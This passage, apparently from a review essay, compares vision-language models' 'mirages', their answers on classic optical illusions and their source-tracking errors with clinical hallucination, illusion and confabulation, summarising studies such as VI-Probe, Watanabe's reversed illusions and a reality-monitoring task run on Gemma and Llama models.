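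Models tend to misjudge how much a missing input matters. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models part of the material for a question and asked what they would answer if they had the rest. One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary or its poster. Supplying the missing half changed 70 per cent of the typical model's answers in that task, but the typical model predicted a change no more than 10 per cent of the time on any of the four tasks. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model that can't guess what a poster shows may do best to predict the same answer again. Stronger evidence is that the models usually described their material as sufficient even when the missing half later changed their answer.

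Anton patients also maintain their claim despite contrary evidence. GPT-5.1 didn't do this in the guessing experiment. When told in the prompt that the picture was gone, it relied on the text of the question. A closer test would be to let a model describe a missing picture, then tell it that nothing was attached and record whether it retracts the description.

### Which clinical term fits

Describing a missing picture resembles clinical hallucination in that there is no stimulus. But the encoder has nothing to process, so no part of the model does anything comparable to perceiving. Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost much of their sight see vivid figures or patterns, is a better example of hallucination without visual input. These people usually know that what they see isn't real.

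Confabulation fits the content of a mirage better. The model fills a gap with something plausible, and doctors already use the word for Anton patients' descriptions of what is in front of them, so it isn't limited to memories. Unawareness of a deficit describes the missing warning rather than the invented picture, and one can occur without the other. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the written reasoning included a statement that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still contained melanoma, so a hospital program that read only that field would record the disease.

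Such responses are harder to classify because they contain invented diagnoses but are not mirages under a definition that excludes responses showing any doubt. Otherwise, raters agree well when the picture is black or absent. Hong and Quan's two raters reached a kappa of 0.94 on whether a response acknowledged a problem with the picture. Raters agree less when the model is given a wrong picture from the same field. Ahmed and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to such pictures, compared with 13 of 140 for black pictures.

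The training experiments indicate that mirages have a different cause from misreadings of a relevant picture. They also indicate that mirages do not all have the same cause, since learning to decline black pictures did not help with wrong ones. None of the clinical terms distinguishes these two kinds of mirage.

The terms do suggest different remedies. Someone who thinks of a mirage as confabulation might train the model to admit ignorance in general. Ahmed and colleagues tried this by training on unanswerable questions about valid pictures, but the mirage rate was 77 per cent, higher than in the original model. Clinicians considering hallucination ask whether there was a stimulus, which suggests checking the input, as the successful methods do. Checking helps least when the picture is a genuine scan of the right kind but from the wrong patient. After the full training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still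 produced mirages for 24 per cent of wrong pictures from the same field.

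## Classic visual illusions shown to vision models

When a model misreads a picture it was given, the error would be an illusion in clinical terms. Researchers can test for this by showing models figures that fool people. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the Ebbinghaus figure, two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. A model that calls the lines or circles unequal seems to share the illusion, but it may only be repeating descriptions of the figure from its training data.

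### Seeing and knowing

Knowing about a visual illusion doesn't make it go away. You can measure the two Müller-Lyer lines, find that they are equal and still see one as longer. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, adds the example of the Ames room, a distorted room that makes a person on one side look much bigger than a person on the other, even to someone who built it.

Pylyshyn used such cases to argue that early vision, which computes such things as the shapes of surfaces, is cognitively impenetrable. This means that a person's beliefs and goals cannot change its result in a way that makes logical sense. Solving a crossword, by contrast, is penetrable, because new information leads to a different answer. On Pylyshyn's account, beliefs can affect only where people direct their attention before early vision begins and how they identify what they see once it is complete.

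*The case for cognitive penetrability* (1999), a reply published alongside the article, disputes this and presents evidence that knowledge affects how people perceive scale. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, argue that experience may change the visual system over a long period, even if learning a fact doesn't. Neither paper disputes that the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after you have measured them.

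Clinical illusions, such as mistaking a crack in the floor for a snake, often disappear more easily than classic visual illusions once the person learns the truth, so the clinical definition doesn't require an illusion to persist. Persistence is still useful evidence, because an error that continues when a person knows better probably comes from perception rather than judgement. It also distinguishes classic visual illusions from the Moses question, which psychologists call a semantic illusion although nothing in it looks different from what it is.

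### Famous figures in the training data

When a vision model says which line in the Müller-Lyer figure is longer, its answer is hard to interpret because the internet is full of such figures, usually with a caption explaining that the lines are equal. A model that answers "equal" may have compared the lines or recalled the caption. A model that answers that one line looks longer may also be recalling what people report seeing.

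Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate such errors in *HallusionBench*. They wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions, most of them about 346 images, and edited about half of the images to change the right answer. They use "language hallucination" for a conclusion drawn without relevant visual input, and "visual illusion" for a misinterpretation of the image. If a model answers correctly about the original image and gives the same answer for the edited version, they class the error as a language hallucination. For instance, when they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, OpenAI's GPT-4V still put Delaware farthest north.

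These rules class 46 per cent of GPT-4V's failures as visual illusions, 22 per cent as language hallucinations and the rest as mixed or uncertain. The shares barely changed when GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers, so the sorting is reliable. But "visual illusion" is close to a catch-all. It covers misread charts, and even answers in which the model is unsure how two lines compare. The rules put 88 per cent of the failures of another model, Qwen-VL, in that class, although Qwen-VL did worse than random guessing on pairs of questions. A model that calls the circles equal in an altered Ebbinghaus figure is classed as having a "language hallucination", so many of the errors outside the "visual illusion" class come from the best-known optical illusions.

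Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, reversed the usual test by drawing pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as Müller-Lyer arrows whose shafts really do differ greatly in length. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini treated most of these look-alikes as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the plain figures that Ullman included to check that the models could answer the questions. A person might mistake one of the look-alikes for the famous illusion at a glance, but would see the difference on looking properly.

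Questions about illusions are also ambiguous, because "Which circle is bigger?" could be about the circles or about how they look. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, therefore asked about each separately. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75 per cent of the pictures, compared with 62.5 per cent for the most common answers of 52 human participants. They then showed GPT-4o altered versions of the illusions it had got right, in which the apparent difference was real. It answered both questions correctly for only 14 per cent of these, while people got all of them right. For 81 per cent, GPT-4o correctly said that one object looked bigger, brighter or longer, but wrongly said that the two were really the same.

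Recall of a famous figure explains Claude 3.5's errors less well. It made the same mistake on 94 per cent of the altered figures it was tested on and on 88 per cent of plain versions without the surrounding circles or arrowheads. It seems to have answered "the same" whenever two shapes were similar, whether or not they resembled an illusion.

*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) attributes such errors to the training data, in which altered versions of famous illusions rarely appear. It also points out that models err in one direction, towards reporting an illusion, whereas a suitable drawing can fool people in either direction. This suggests a better experiment: reverse the drawing and check whether the model's answer reverses too.

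### When the picture changes and the answer doesn't

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a program that generates variants of 27 classic illusions. In the changed version of a figure, the property in question actually differs, so the two Ebbinghaus circles, for example, are no longer equal. Each version also has a control without the inducers, the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. Sun and colleagues asked every question in both directions ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?") and gave credit only if both answers were right.

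They compared how far accuracy falls with and without the inducers:

R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on changed illusions| / |accuracy on original controls − accuracy on changed controls|

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. An R well above 1 means that changing the figure hurts performance more when the inducers are present, as one would expect if the model recognises the illusion and recalls the standard answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 15 models.

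| Model | Original illusion | Changed illusion | Original control | Changed control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78 | 16 | 89 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 almost always gave the textbook answer, whatever the picture showed. It could detect many of the differences, since it got 52 per cent of the changed controls right. In another test, Sun and colleagues removed the two middle circles from the Ebbinghaus figure, leaving only the surrounding ones, and GPT-5 still answered that the missing circles were the same size. This closely resembles describing a picture that was never attached. None of the Claude or Qwen models made this error with the Ebbinghaus figure.

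Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's errors to memory, those of Claude Opus 4.1 to competition between memory and perception, and those of the Qwen models to limited vision. The evidence for the memory explanation of GPT-5's errors is strong, but R can't support the contrast between Opus and Qwen3-VL-32B, because their R values are nearly the same. The changed controls are better evidence. Qwen3-VL-32B got only 24 per cent of them right, so it often missed a difference even when there was no illusion to recall.

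A low R is also hard to interpret. Haiku's R is low because it did about equally badly on original and changed illusions, yet it scored far higher than Opus and GPT-5 on the changed ones. Capable models may do worse on this test because they have memorized the famous figures better.

When the models were told to set aside what they knew and rely only on what was visible, GPT-5's accuracy on size illusions rose from 2 to 66 per cent for changed figures but fell from 98 to 14 per cent for the originals. Sun and colleagues describe this as a switch from recall to visual analysis, but visual analysis ought to show that equal circles are equal. GPT-5 got every equal pair right when there were no inducers, and mostly failed to report that the pairs were equal when inducers were present. This is consistent with the inducers distorting its comparison, as they do in people. GPT-5 may instead have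 taken "direct visual perception" to mean how the figure looks, and recalled that people see a difference.

### Watanabe's reversed illusions

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested whether models follow the inducers, the parts of a picture that cause the illusion. Watanabe redrew 25 illusions in varied colours, sizes and layouts so that models couldn't have seen the exact pictures before. Each illusion had a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the inducers. Reversing the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, swaps the arrowheads, so that a person would see the other line as longer. There were four drawings of each version, for a total of 300 pictures.

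Watanabe asked about every picture in eight ways. One question was neutral ("Which line looks longer?"), one included a warning not to be fooled by appearances, and one was about the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?"). Three others identified the figure as an illusion, gave the kind of illusion, or named it. Another gave the truth before asking about appearance: "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" The last included a false statement that the line people see as shorter was slightly longer. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered each question many times, with and without "thinking" (reasoning generated before the answer), for a total of 460,800 answers.

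The wording "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick a side, and a model may simply prefer the word "top". For the 13 illusions in which the model has to choose between two sides, Watanabe therefore measured

D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other)

where n_illusion is the number of answers naming the side that people see as longer, lighter or larger, and n_other is the number naming the other side. Answers of "same" don't count.

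Suppose a model sees ten normal figures, in which the top line looks longer to people, and ten reversed ones, in which the bottom line does. If it always answers "top", it agrees with people only on the ten normal figures, so D = 10 / 20 = 0.5. If it agrees with people on nine normal figures and eight reversed ones, D = 17 / 20 = 0.85. A fixed preference for one side can't raise D above 0.5, because the reversal cancels it out. But D can be high even if the model almost always answers "same", so we also need to know how often it picked a side.

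The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether lines look parallel. For these, Watanabe took the share of answers on the illusions that matched the illusory effect and subtracted the same share on the controls. A model that reports movement in 99 per cent of both the illusions and the controls scores zero.

| Model | Illusion answers, asked for physical fact | Illusion answers, told the truth and asked about appearance | Average D, told the truth | Illusions where answers depended on the inducers |
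|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Illusion answers almost disappeared when the question was about physical fact. They returned when it was about appearance, and neither naming the illusion nor stating the truth removed them. Even with the truth stated, Sonnet with thinking chose the illusion side in 85 per cent of the answers that named a side (95 per cent confidence interval 74 to 96), and in all such answers for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures.

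Adding a false statement to the prompt gave a similar result. On control pictures, where the two sides were equal, Sonnet usually named whichever side the prompt had falsely called larger. On the illusions, it usually contradicted the false statement and named the side people would choose. The inducers therefore influenced its answer more than the false statement did.

The results varied widely between illusions. The Ponzo figure, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, did not have this effect on Sonnet. Ponzo is among the best-known illusions, so a model that relied only on textbook knowledge might have been expected to report it. But Watanabe didn't test the drawings on people, and a Ponzo figure that Shinozaki and colleagues drew for their own study fooled only 29 per cent of their participants.

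### The same answer without the illusion

Some controls count against the idea that the models see as people do. The Fraser spiral is a set of separate circles that look like a spiral because they are drawn in a twisted pattern. When Watanabe removed the twist, the models still reported a spiral. The Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings are illusions that seem to move, and the models reported movement even in versions without the features that cause the effect. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't drawn. Sonnet reported a triangle more often when the notches faced outwards, which should destroy the impression, than when they faced inwards.

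The two models responded differently to the fifth figure, the rotating snakes. Both described the control as rotating, although people don't see it move. The direction in which people see the figure rotate depends on the order of its light and dark patches. In 99 per cent of its answers to the neutral question that picked a direction, Sonnet with thinking picked the one people would see. Haiku gave the same direction whatever the order. Sonnet was evidently using the picture, even though it also reported rotation in the control.

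The models' reasoning also suggests recall. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of their thinking showed that they named the illusion and its typical answer before answering. Thinking also raised Haiku's average D from about chance to 0.77. A perceptual distortion should be present before any reasoning starts, so most of Haiku's apparent illusions probably came from working out what a person would say. This explanation is less convincing for Sonnet, whose answers followed the inducers nearly as closely without thinking.

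### Distorted processing or recall

A model can give the same answer about an illusion through distorted processing or through recall. In distorted processing, the inducers change how the model computes the property it has to report. For example, arrowheads alter its estimate of a line's length. In recall, the model recognises the type of figure and reports what it has learned about similar figures instead of examining the one shown. Only distorted processing is an illusion in the perceptual sense, because the model gets the stimulus wrong. A model that relies on recall may have an accurate estimate of both lines and not use it, as seems to happen when GPT-5 repeats the textbook answer.

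Recall may count as an illusion in the clinical sense if the model fails to register that the figure was altered, because it then mistakes the altered figure for the famous one, much as a person might mistake a crack for a snake. But the term doesn't fit GPT-5's answers about the size of circles that weren't there, because there was no circle to misperceive.

Reversing the inducers shows that a model isn't recalling a single fixed answer, but it could still be recalling a rule. A model might have learned that the line with outward-pointing tails looks longer to people. It could then find the tails in a new drawing and name that line without misjudging its length. Watanabe acknowledges this and says the data can't show whether models have something like human illusions or have learned how people describe such figures.

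The correct answers about physical fact also don't show whether the illusions distort the models' estimates or the models are recalling a rule. In all of Watanabe's illusions, the true answer to a question about size, length or shade was "same", which is also the textbook answer. The models detected real differences of 10 per cent, but Watanabe included these only in controls without inducers. A better test would combine inducers with real differences of many sizes. If the arrowheads distort the model's estimate, it should call the lines equal only when a real difference cancels the distortion. If it is recalling a rule, its answers about actual length should be accurate throughout.

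*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) comes closer to this by measuring the size of an error. The observer sees part of a line inside a circle and says which of 11 dots in a column the line would reach if extended. The correct answer is the top dot, but one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, typically chose a dot four to six places below it, erring in the same direction as people. Naming the illusion or asking the model to suppress its prior knowledge made no real difference. Stating the correct dot nearly eliminated the error, but that is weak evidence against an illusion, since the model could just repeat the number.

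Probes on the model's image encoder recovered the line's true direction six to eight times more accurately than the model's answers did, so the error must arise after the encoder. If perception ends at the encoder, the model misjudged a correctly perceived line, but if perception includes the text generator's processing of the image, this may be a real illusion. Pylyshyn could draw on a century of research on human vision to separate perception from judgment, but there is no agreed way to do so in a vision-language model. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside illusions, in which a model's answers follow expectation even though its activations still encode what the picture shows.

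Distorted processing can arise without textbook knowledge of illusions. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, studied networks that remove noise from images. Their main network was trained only on photographs of churches. When they showed it pictures in which two patches of the same colour look different to people because of their surroundings, some of its internal layers responded differently to the two patches. Switching off 140 channels that were sensitive to the illusion weakened this response in another layer by 44 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for random channels. However, transplanting the response into the processing of an ordinary picture didn't measurably change the picture the network produced, so the network has something like an illusion internally but doesn't make the corresponding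 error in its output.

### What the distinction predicts about remedies

If the cause is recall, training a model on altered figures or telling it to compare what is in the image should help. If the cause is distorted processing, instructions should do little, as with people, and the remedy is to remove the inducers or correct the processing. GPT-5's response to instructions suggests that many of its errors on altered figures come from recall. But the instruction also ruined its answers on the originals, so it isn't safe to use without knowing whether a figure has been altered.

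Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, mostly altered the pictures before showing them to the model. For some illusions of size, they cut out the two shapes and laid one over a mirror image of the other, so that any difference showed up as a ring. On 63 hand-checked pictures, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 63 per cent of the time without help and 98 per cent with altered pictures, tailored prompts and a majority vote over five answers. On the full set of 630, it reached 90 per cent.

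Zha and colleagues infer from this that the altered pictures no longer trigger recall. They may be right, but removing the inducers would work equally well if the cause were distorted processing, so the success doesn't identify the cause. Their method also needed a separate procedure for each type of illusion. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they left the picture unchanged and told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic, which favours the textbook answer but risks missing a small, real difference. Across the full set, Claude answered correctly for 99 per cent of the original illusions and 82 per cent of the changed ones.

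## Confabulation in patients and source memory in models

Confabulation can start with only a question, unlike an illusion, which depends on something the patient sees or hears. De Boer and colleagues compare chatbots with patients who confabulate, assuming that both fill gaps. Neurologists and psychologists have tested this idea in patients for decades.

### Two patients

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, describe a 58-year-old woman with severe amnesia. She had had a burst aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened artery wall, on the anterior communicating artery, which lies beneath the frontal lobes. Her children were all adults, but one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because, she said, she had to look after her little boy, who hadn't been fed. She also walked out of a test session to watch her children,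 who she said were playing on the terrace, and went into another patient's room, saying it was her living room.

Yet she didn't always invent something when her memory failed. When the researchers asked her to recall a list of words, she gave no false ones, and she was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list at all.

The second patient was a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that when a doctor asked how her illness began, she described a sore throat so bad that she couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor. Only her age makes the story odd. Most confabulations are similarly ordinary in content. In one study that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite, less than 5 per cent were bizarre or implausible.

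### Several kinds of confabulation

Doctors have long suspected that there is more than one kind of confabulation. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the distinction to the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which cover a lapse of memory. In 1972 Berlyne distinguished fantastic confabulations from momentary ones, which draw on real memories and can arise in response to a question. Kopelman revised the terms in 1987 to "provoked" and "spontaneous". In Kopelman's view, a provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory, while a spontaneous one requires both amnesia and frontal lobe damage.

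Schnider and colleagues tested others' view that spontaneous confabulation is simply a severe form of provoked confabulation. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words each patient added when recalling a word list, and classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false idea. If the spontaneous form were just more severe, the six patients who had done so should have added more false words than the other ten, but they didn't.

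The woman with the suitcase added none, and healthy people typically add one or none. A 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car added 37, but she never confabulated in conversation. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Each form of confabulation can occur without the other, so neither can be a milder version of the other.

In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues divided confabulation further and looked for what predicted each form in 29 patients with amnesia.

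| Form | What the patient does | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Adds false words when recalling a list | None of the abilities measured |
| Momentary | Gives false answers to questions | Slow switching between tasks, answering questions about things that don't exist, and mixing up two rounds of a picture test |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acts on false ideas and is disoriented | Mixing up the two rounds, and failing to drop expectations that no longer hold |
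| Fantastic | Tells impossible stories | Widespread memory and thinking problems, in the only patient with this form |

The patient with fantastic confabulations was a 34-year-old man who said that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy. He gave more false answers to questions than anyone else in the study but added only one false word to the list.

The four forms overlap. Patients who act on false ideas also tend to talk about them, so Nahum and colleagues treat the third form as a special case of the second with a cause of its own. Even so, confabulation as a whole does not clearly have a distinct cause in patients, so the category is an uncertain guide to causes in models.

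### Why "filling gaps" is too simple

Schnider and colleagues tested whether patients fill gaps in memory by asking about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Nobody can remember Princess Lolita, so anyone who answers is filling a gap. Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. These differences could easily be due to chance, and nine of the 15 patients tested answered none. However, three patients answered more than any healthy person did.

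Patients may not have a memory gap to fill, either. Some spontaneous confabulators scored in the normal range on tests of whether they had seen a picture or nonsense word before, so they were storing new information. Dalla Barba and La Corte add that confabulating patients, like everyone else, usually say they don't know when asked what they did on 13 March 1985.

Nahum and colleagues' later results partly revive the gap-filling idea. Patients who answered more questions about non-existent things also gave more momentary confabulations (a correlation of 0.69). But this is weaker evidence than it seems because the two measures overlap. Explaining who the non-existent Princess Lolita is counts as a momentary confabulation too. Gap filling probably contributes to some false answers in conversation, but it doesn't explain why a patient packs a suitcase.

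Some chatbots fit the gap-filling description better than most of these patients do. Bang and colleagues asked about an imaginary Hong Kong bookshop, which is the same kind of test as the Princess Lolita question, and a model fails it by describing the shop. Dalla Barba and La Corte also point out that patients who have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides, and with it all memory of personal events, don't confabulate, so confabulation seems to require a memory that is impaired but still working.

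### Four explanations

Schnider's explanation is that the brain normally filters out memories that have nothing to do with the present, and that spontaneous confabulators have lost this filter. The test for it has two rounds. In the first, patients watch a series of pictures and say which ones they have already seen. About an hour later they see the same pictures in a different order, and must now pick out only those that have repeated within the second round. Every picture looks familiar, so familiarity is no longer any help. The researchers calculate

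confusion = (false alarms / hits in round 2) − (false alarms / hits in round 1)

A hit is a repeat that the patient correctly identifies, and a false alarm is a picture the patient wrongly calls a repeat. A patient with 30 hits in each round, 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second would score 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. In the 1996 study, every spontaneous confabulator who took the test scored higher than every other patient. In Nahum and colleagues' study, spontaneous confabulators averaged 0.52 and the other patients averaged 0.18.

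In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013), Schnider links the filter to extinction, the ability to stop expecting something that no longer happens. Animals need it to abandon a place where they used to find food. One of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients of her own, and never learned from their absence. Nahum and colleagues measured extinction by asking people to predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. After the disk failed to appear on the usual face, spontaneous confabulators stuck with that face 74 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other patients.

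The theory covers only confabulations that arise from confusion about the present, as Schnider acknowledges. It also doesn't explain why only a minority of people with typical damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the region just above the eyes, stay confused for long. The picture test isn't specific to confabulation. Schnider cites a study in which people with schizophrenia who were actively hallucinating also failed it. Psychiatry classes hallucination separately from confabulation, but the two may share part of a cause.

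Moscovitch and Gilboa attribute confabulation to faulty strategic retrieval, which means deliberately searching memory and checking what comes up. Without the check, patients accept the first thing that comes to mind as a memory. As evidence, they report that confabulating patients give more wrong details about historical events, fairy tales and Bible stories as well as about their own lives, which is hard to explain as confusion about the present. Schnider accepts that poor checking may contribute in some patients, but found that the brain's electrical signals differ between rejecting a picture that only resembles an earlier one and rejecting a picture from an earlier round.

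Dalla Barba and La Corte object to both theories. They argue that a filter or checker that can tell true memories from false ones is a little person inside the head, whose own judgement then needs explaining. They also doubt that the brain could verify a memory of last night's dinner in 200 to 300 milliseconds, when Schnider's filter is supposed to act. But Schnider claims that the filter acts before the brain has recognised what the memory contains, so it wouldn't have to verify the memory's content.

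Dalla Barba and La Corte propose that confabulation is a disorder of personal time, the sense of having a past, a present and a future. In their theory, patients mistake things they have done many times for single events, which would explain why hospital patients asked about yesterday often describe a working day. In an experiment they cite, people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen once, but other patients with amnesia did not. Dalla Barba and La Corte also think at least part of the hippocampus must work for a patient to confabulate. A review of 79 cases found no damage there, though Schnider says some confabulating patients have extensive damage. They reply that in the known cases the damage was incomplete.

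The psychologist Marcia Johnson attributes confabulation to a failure of reality monitoring, the process of judging whether a remembered item came from outside or from one's own mind. According to Johnson and Raye, memories of real events contain more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them, and people use these differences to tell them apart. If the judgement fails, a patient who has only thought about going home may remember having gone. But when Johnson and colleagues compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal damage and didn't confabulate, they all judged sources equally badly. Poor reality monitoring therefore can't be enough to cause confabulation, though it may accompany it.

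### What could apply to a model

Chatbots have no personal past, so Dalla Barba and La Corte's theory can't apply to them as it stands, but a narrower part of it might. A model asked about a little-known event could give the details that such events usually have, much as the patients report their routine instead of what happened on a particular day.

Out-of-date answers from models partly resemble the errors that the filter theory describes in patients. A model that says Lionel Messi still plays for Barcelona is repeating something that used to be true. The parallel is closer when the model says this with a current news report in its context, since Schnider's patients also had the evidence around them. But a patient who recovers learns to drop the old expectation, whereas a chatbot's parameters don't normally change during a conversation, so a correction lasts only while it remains in the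 context.

The strategic retrieval account applies more easily to models because it covers errors about fairy tales as well as one's own life. It describes two steps, producing a candidate and checking it, and engineers can add or remove the second step in a model. De Boer and colleagues make this comparison, describing an "editor" in the human mind that checks whether a memory fits the task and what the person has already said.

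Reality monitoring is the easiest of the four to test, because a conversation's transcript shows who supplied what. De Boer and colleagues say that models lack robust source tracking, but they offer no measurements.

### Testing reality monitoring in six models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a task that psychologists use with people. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models, all of which anyone can download. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to invent the second. It then rated how closely the two words were related, judged whether it had been given the second word or had invented it, and gave its confidence from 1 to 6.

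In the first experiment, the model judged each word soon after writing it, either in the same reply or a couple of turns later. Every model correctly identified all of its own words. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the word was still in the text, and partly because the models tended to claim words as their own, and a model that always answered "mine" would get the same score.

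Scores on supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 70B got 94 per cent right when it did the whole task in one reply and 100 per cent when the task was split into separate turns. Gemma 3 12B, one of the two smallest models, got only 48 per cent right in separate turns.

### Misread words

Some of these errors began before the model judged anything, when it failed to copy the word it was given. Ranjan and colleagues call this a "reading hallucination". Suppose a model receives "bed" and "pillow" but writes "blanket" instead of "pillow", then says that the second word was its own. The researchers would mark this wrong because they supplied the second word, but the model did come up with "blanket". They recognise that the question no longer has a proper answer.

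Misreading was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer about supplied words. For four of the six models, estimated accuracy was 95 per cent or more when they copied the word correctly. Splitting the task into separate turns improved Gemma 3 12B's copying but worsened its judgement of sources. In a single reply, it miscopied 63 per cent of supplied words but attributed all 53 correctly copied words to the right source. In separate turns, it miscopied only 10 per cent but attributed barely half of the 129 correctly copied words to the right source.

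In clinical terms, miscopying a word resembles an illusion, whereas copying it correctly but attributing it to the wrong source is a failure of reality monitoring. The task therefore separates two errors that can produce the same wrong answer.

### What changed after a delay

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering questions about where the words came from. Ranjan and colleagues ran 200 conversations for each model in each condition. In half the conditions, they told the model after each answer whether it was right. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

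| Condition | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Both together | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

After the delay, the models did better on supplied words than on their own. Ranjan and colleagues see this as consistent with Johnson and Raye's account, in which details of the outside source help people recognise it later. The last column suggests a simpler explanation for much of the advantage, which is that the models tended to answer "supplied" for both kinds of word. Without feedback, they gave that answer for 76 per cent of the supplied words and 62 per cent of their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations.

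The measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, written d′, leaves this preference out:

d′ = z(share of own words called own) − z(share of supplied words called own)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A model that calls both kinds of word its own equally often has a d′ of zero, even if it favours one answer. Without feedback, most models had a d′ close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 in the shorter conversations, equivalent to about 84 per cent correct for a model that favours neither answer.

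Misreading doesn't explain these failures. Without feedback, the models correctly judged 79 per cent of the supplied words they had copied accurately and 68 per cent of those they had misread. With feedback, they did slightly better on the misread words than on the accurately copied ones.

The word "delay" may also mislead, because nothing fades from a model's context as time passes. The earlier turns should still be there when the model is questioned. But Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the software's default, so in a long conversation the software may have dropped the earliest turns, leaving the model with no record of them. Doubling the number of pairs lowered Llama 3.3's d′ only from 2.01 to 1.62, which suggests that dropped turns weren't a large problem for that model, but the study doesn't rule out the problem for the others.

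### Feedback and confidence

Feedback removed the preference for "supplied" and raised the odds of misreading a supplied word almost fourfold. It didn't make the models more accurate on average, but individual models varied widely. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95. A score that far below zero means the model could partly tell the two sources apart but gave the answers the wrong way round. An engineer who saw only the low accuracy might conclude that the model had no information about sources.

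Llama 3.3's confidence became misleading as its answers improved. Given one right and one wrong answer, its confidence was higher for the right one only about 34 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Among supplied words alone, however, its confidence became a better indicator of whether an answer was right with feedback. The overall figure fell because its confidence also differed between supplied words and its own. Across all the models after a delay, confidence depended mainly on which model gave the answer and hardly at all on whether the answer was right.

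### How people compare

The word pairs came from an earlier experiment with people, who tended to mistake words they had imagined for words they had seen. The models without feedback erred in the same direction. People were about as sure of their wrong answers about imagined words as of their right ones. People usually score well above chance on such tasks but far from perfectly. Several models did better than that when they judged each word immediately, and most did worse after the delay. This comparison is rough because the human studies differed in design and number of trials.

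Closely related words affect people and the models differently, which suggests that their errors have different causes. People form more false memories when words are closely related, because a related word comes to mind so easily that thinking of it leaves little trace in memory. In the models, closely related pairs slightly reduced misreading, presumably because the model would have predicted the supplied word anyway.

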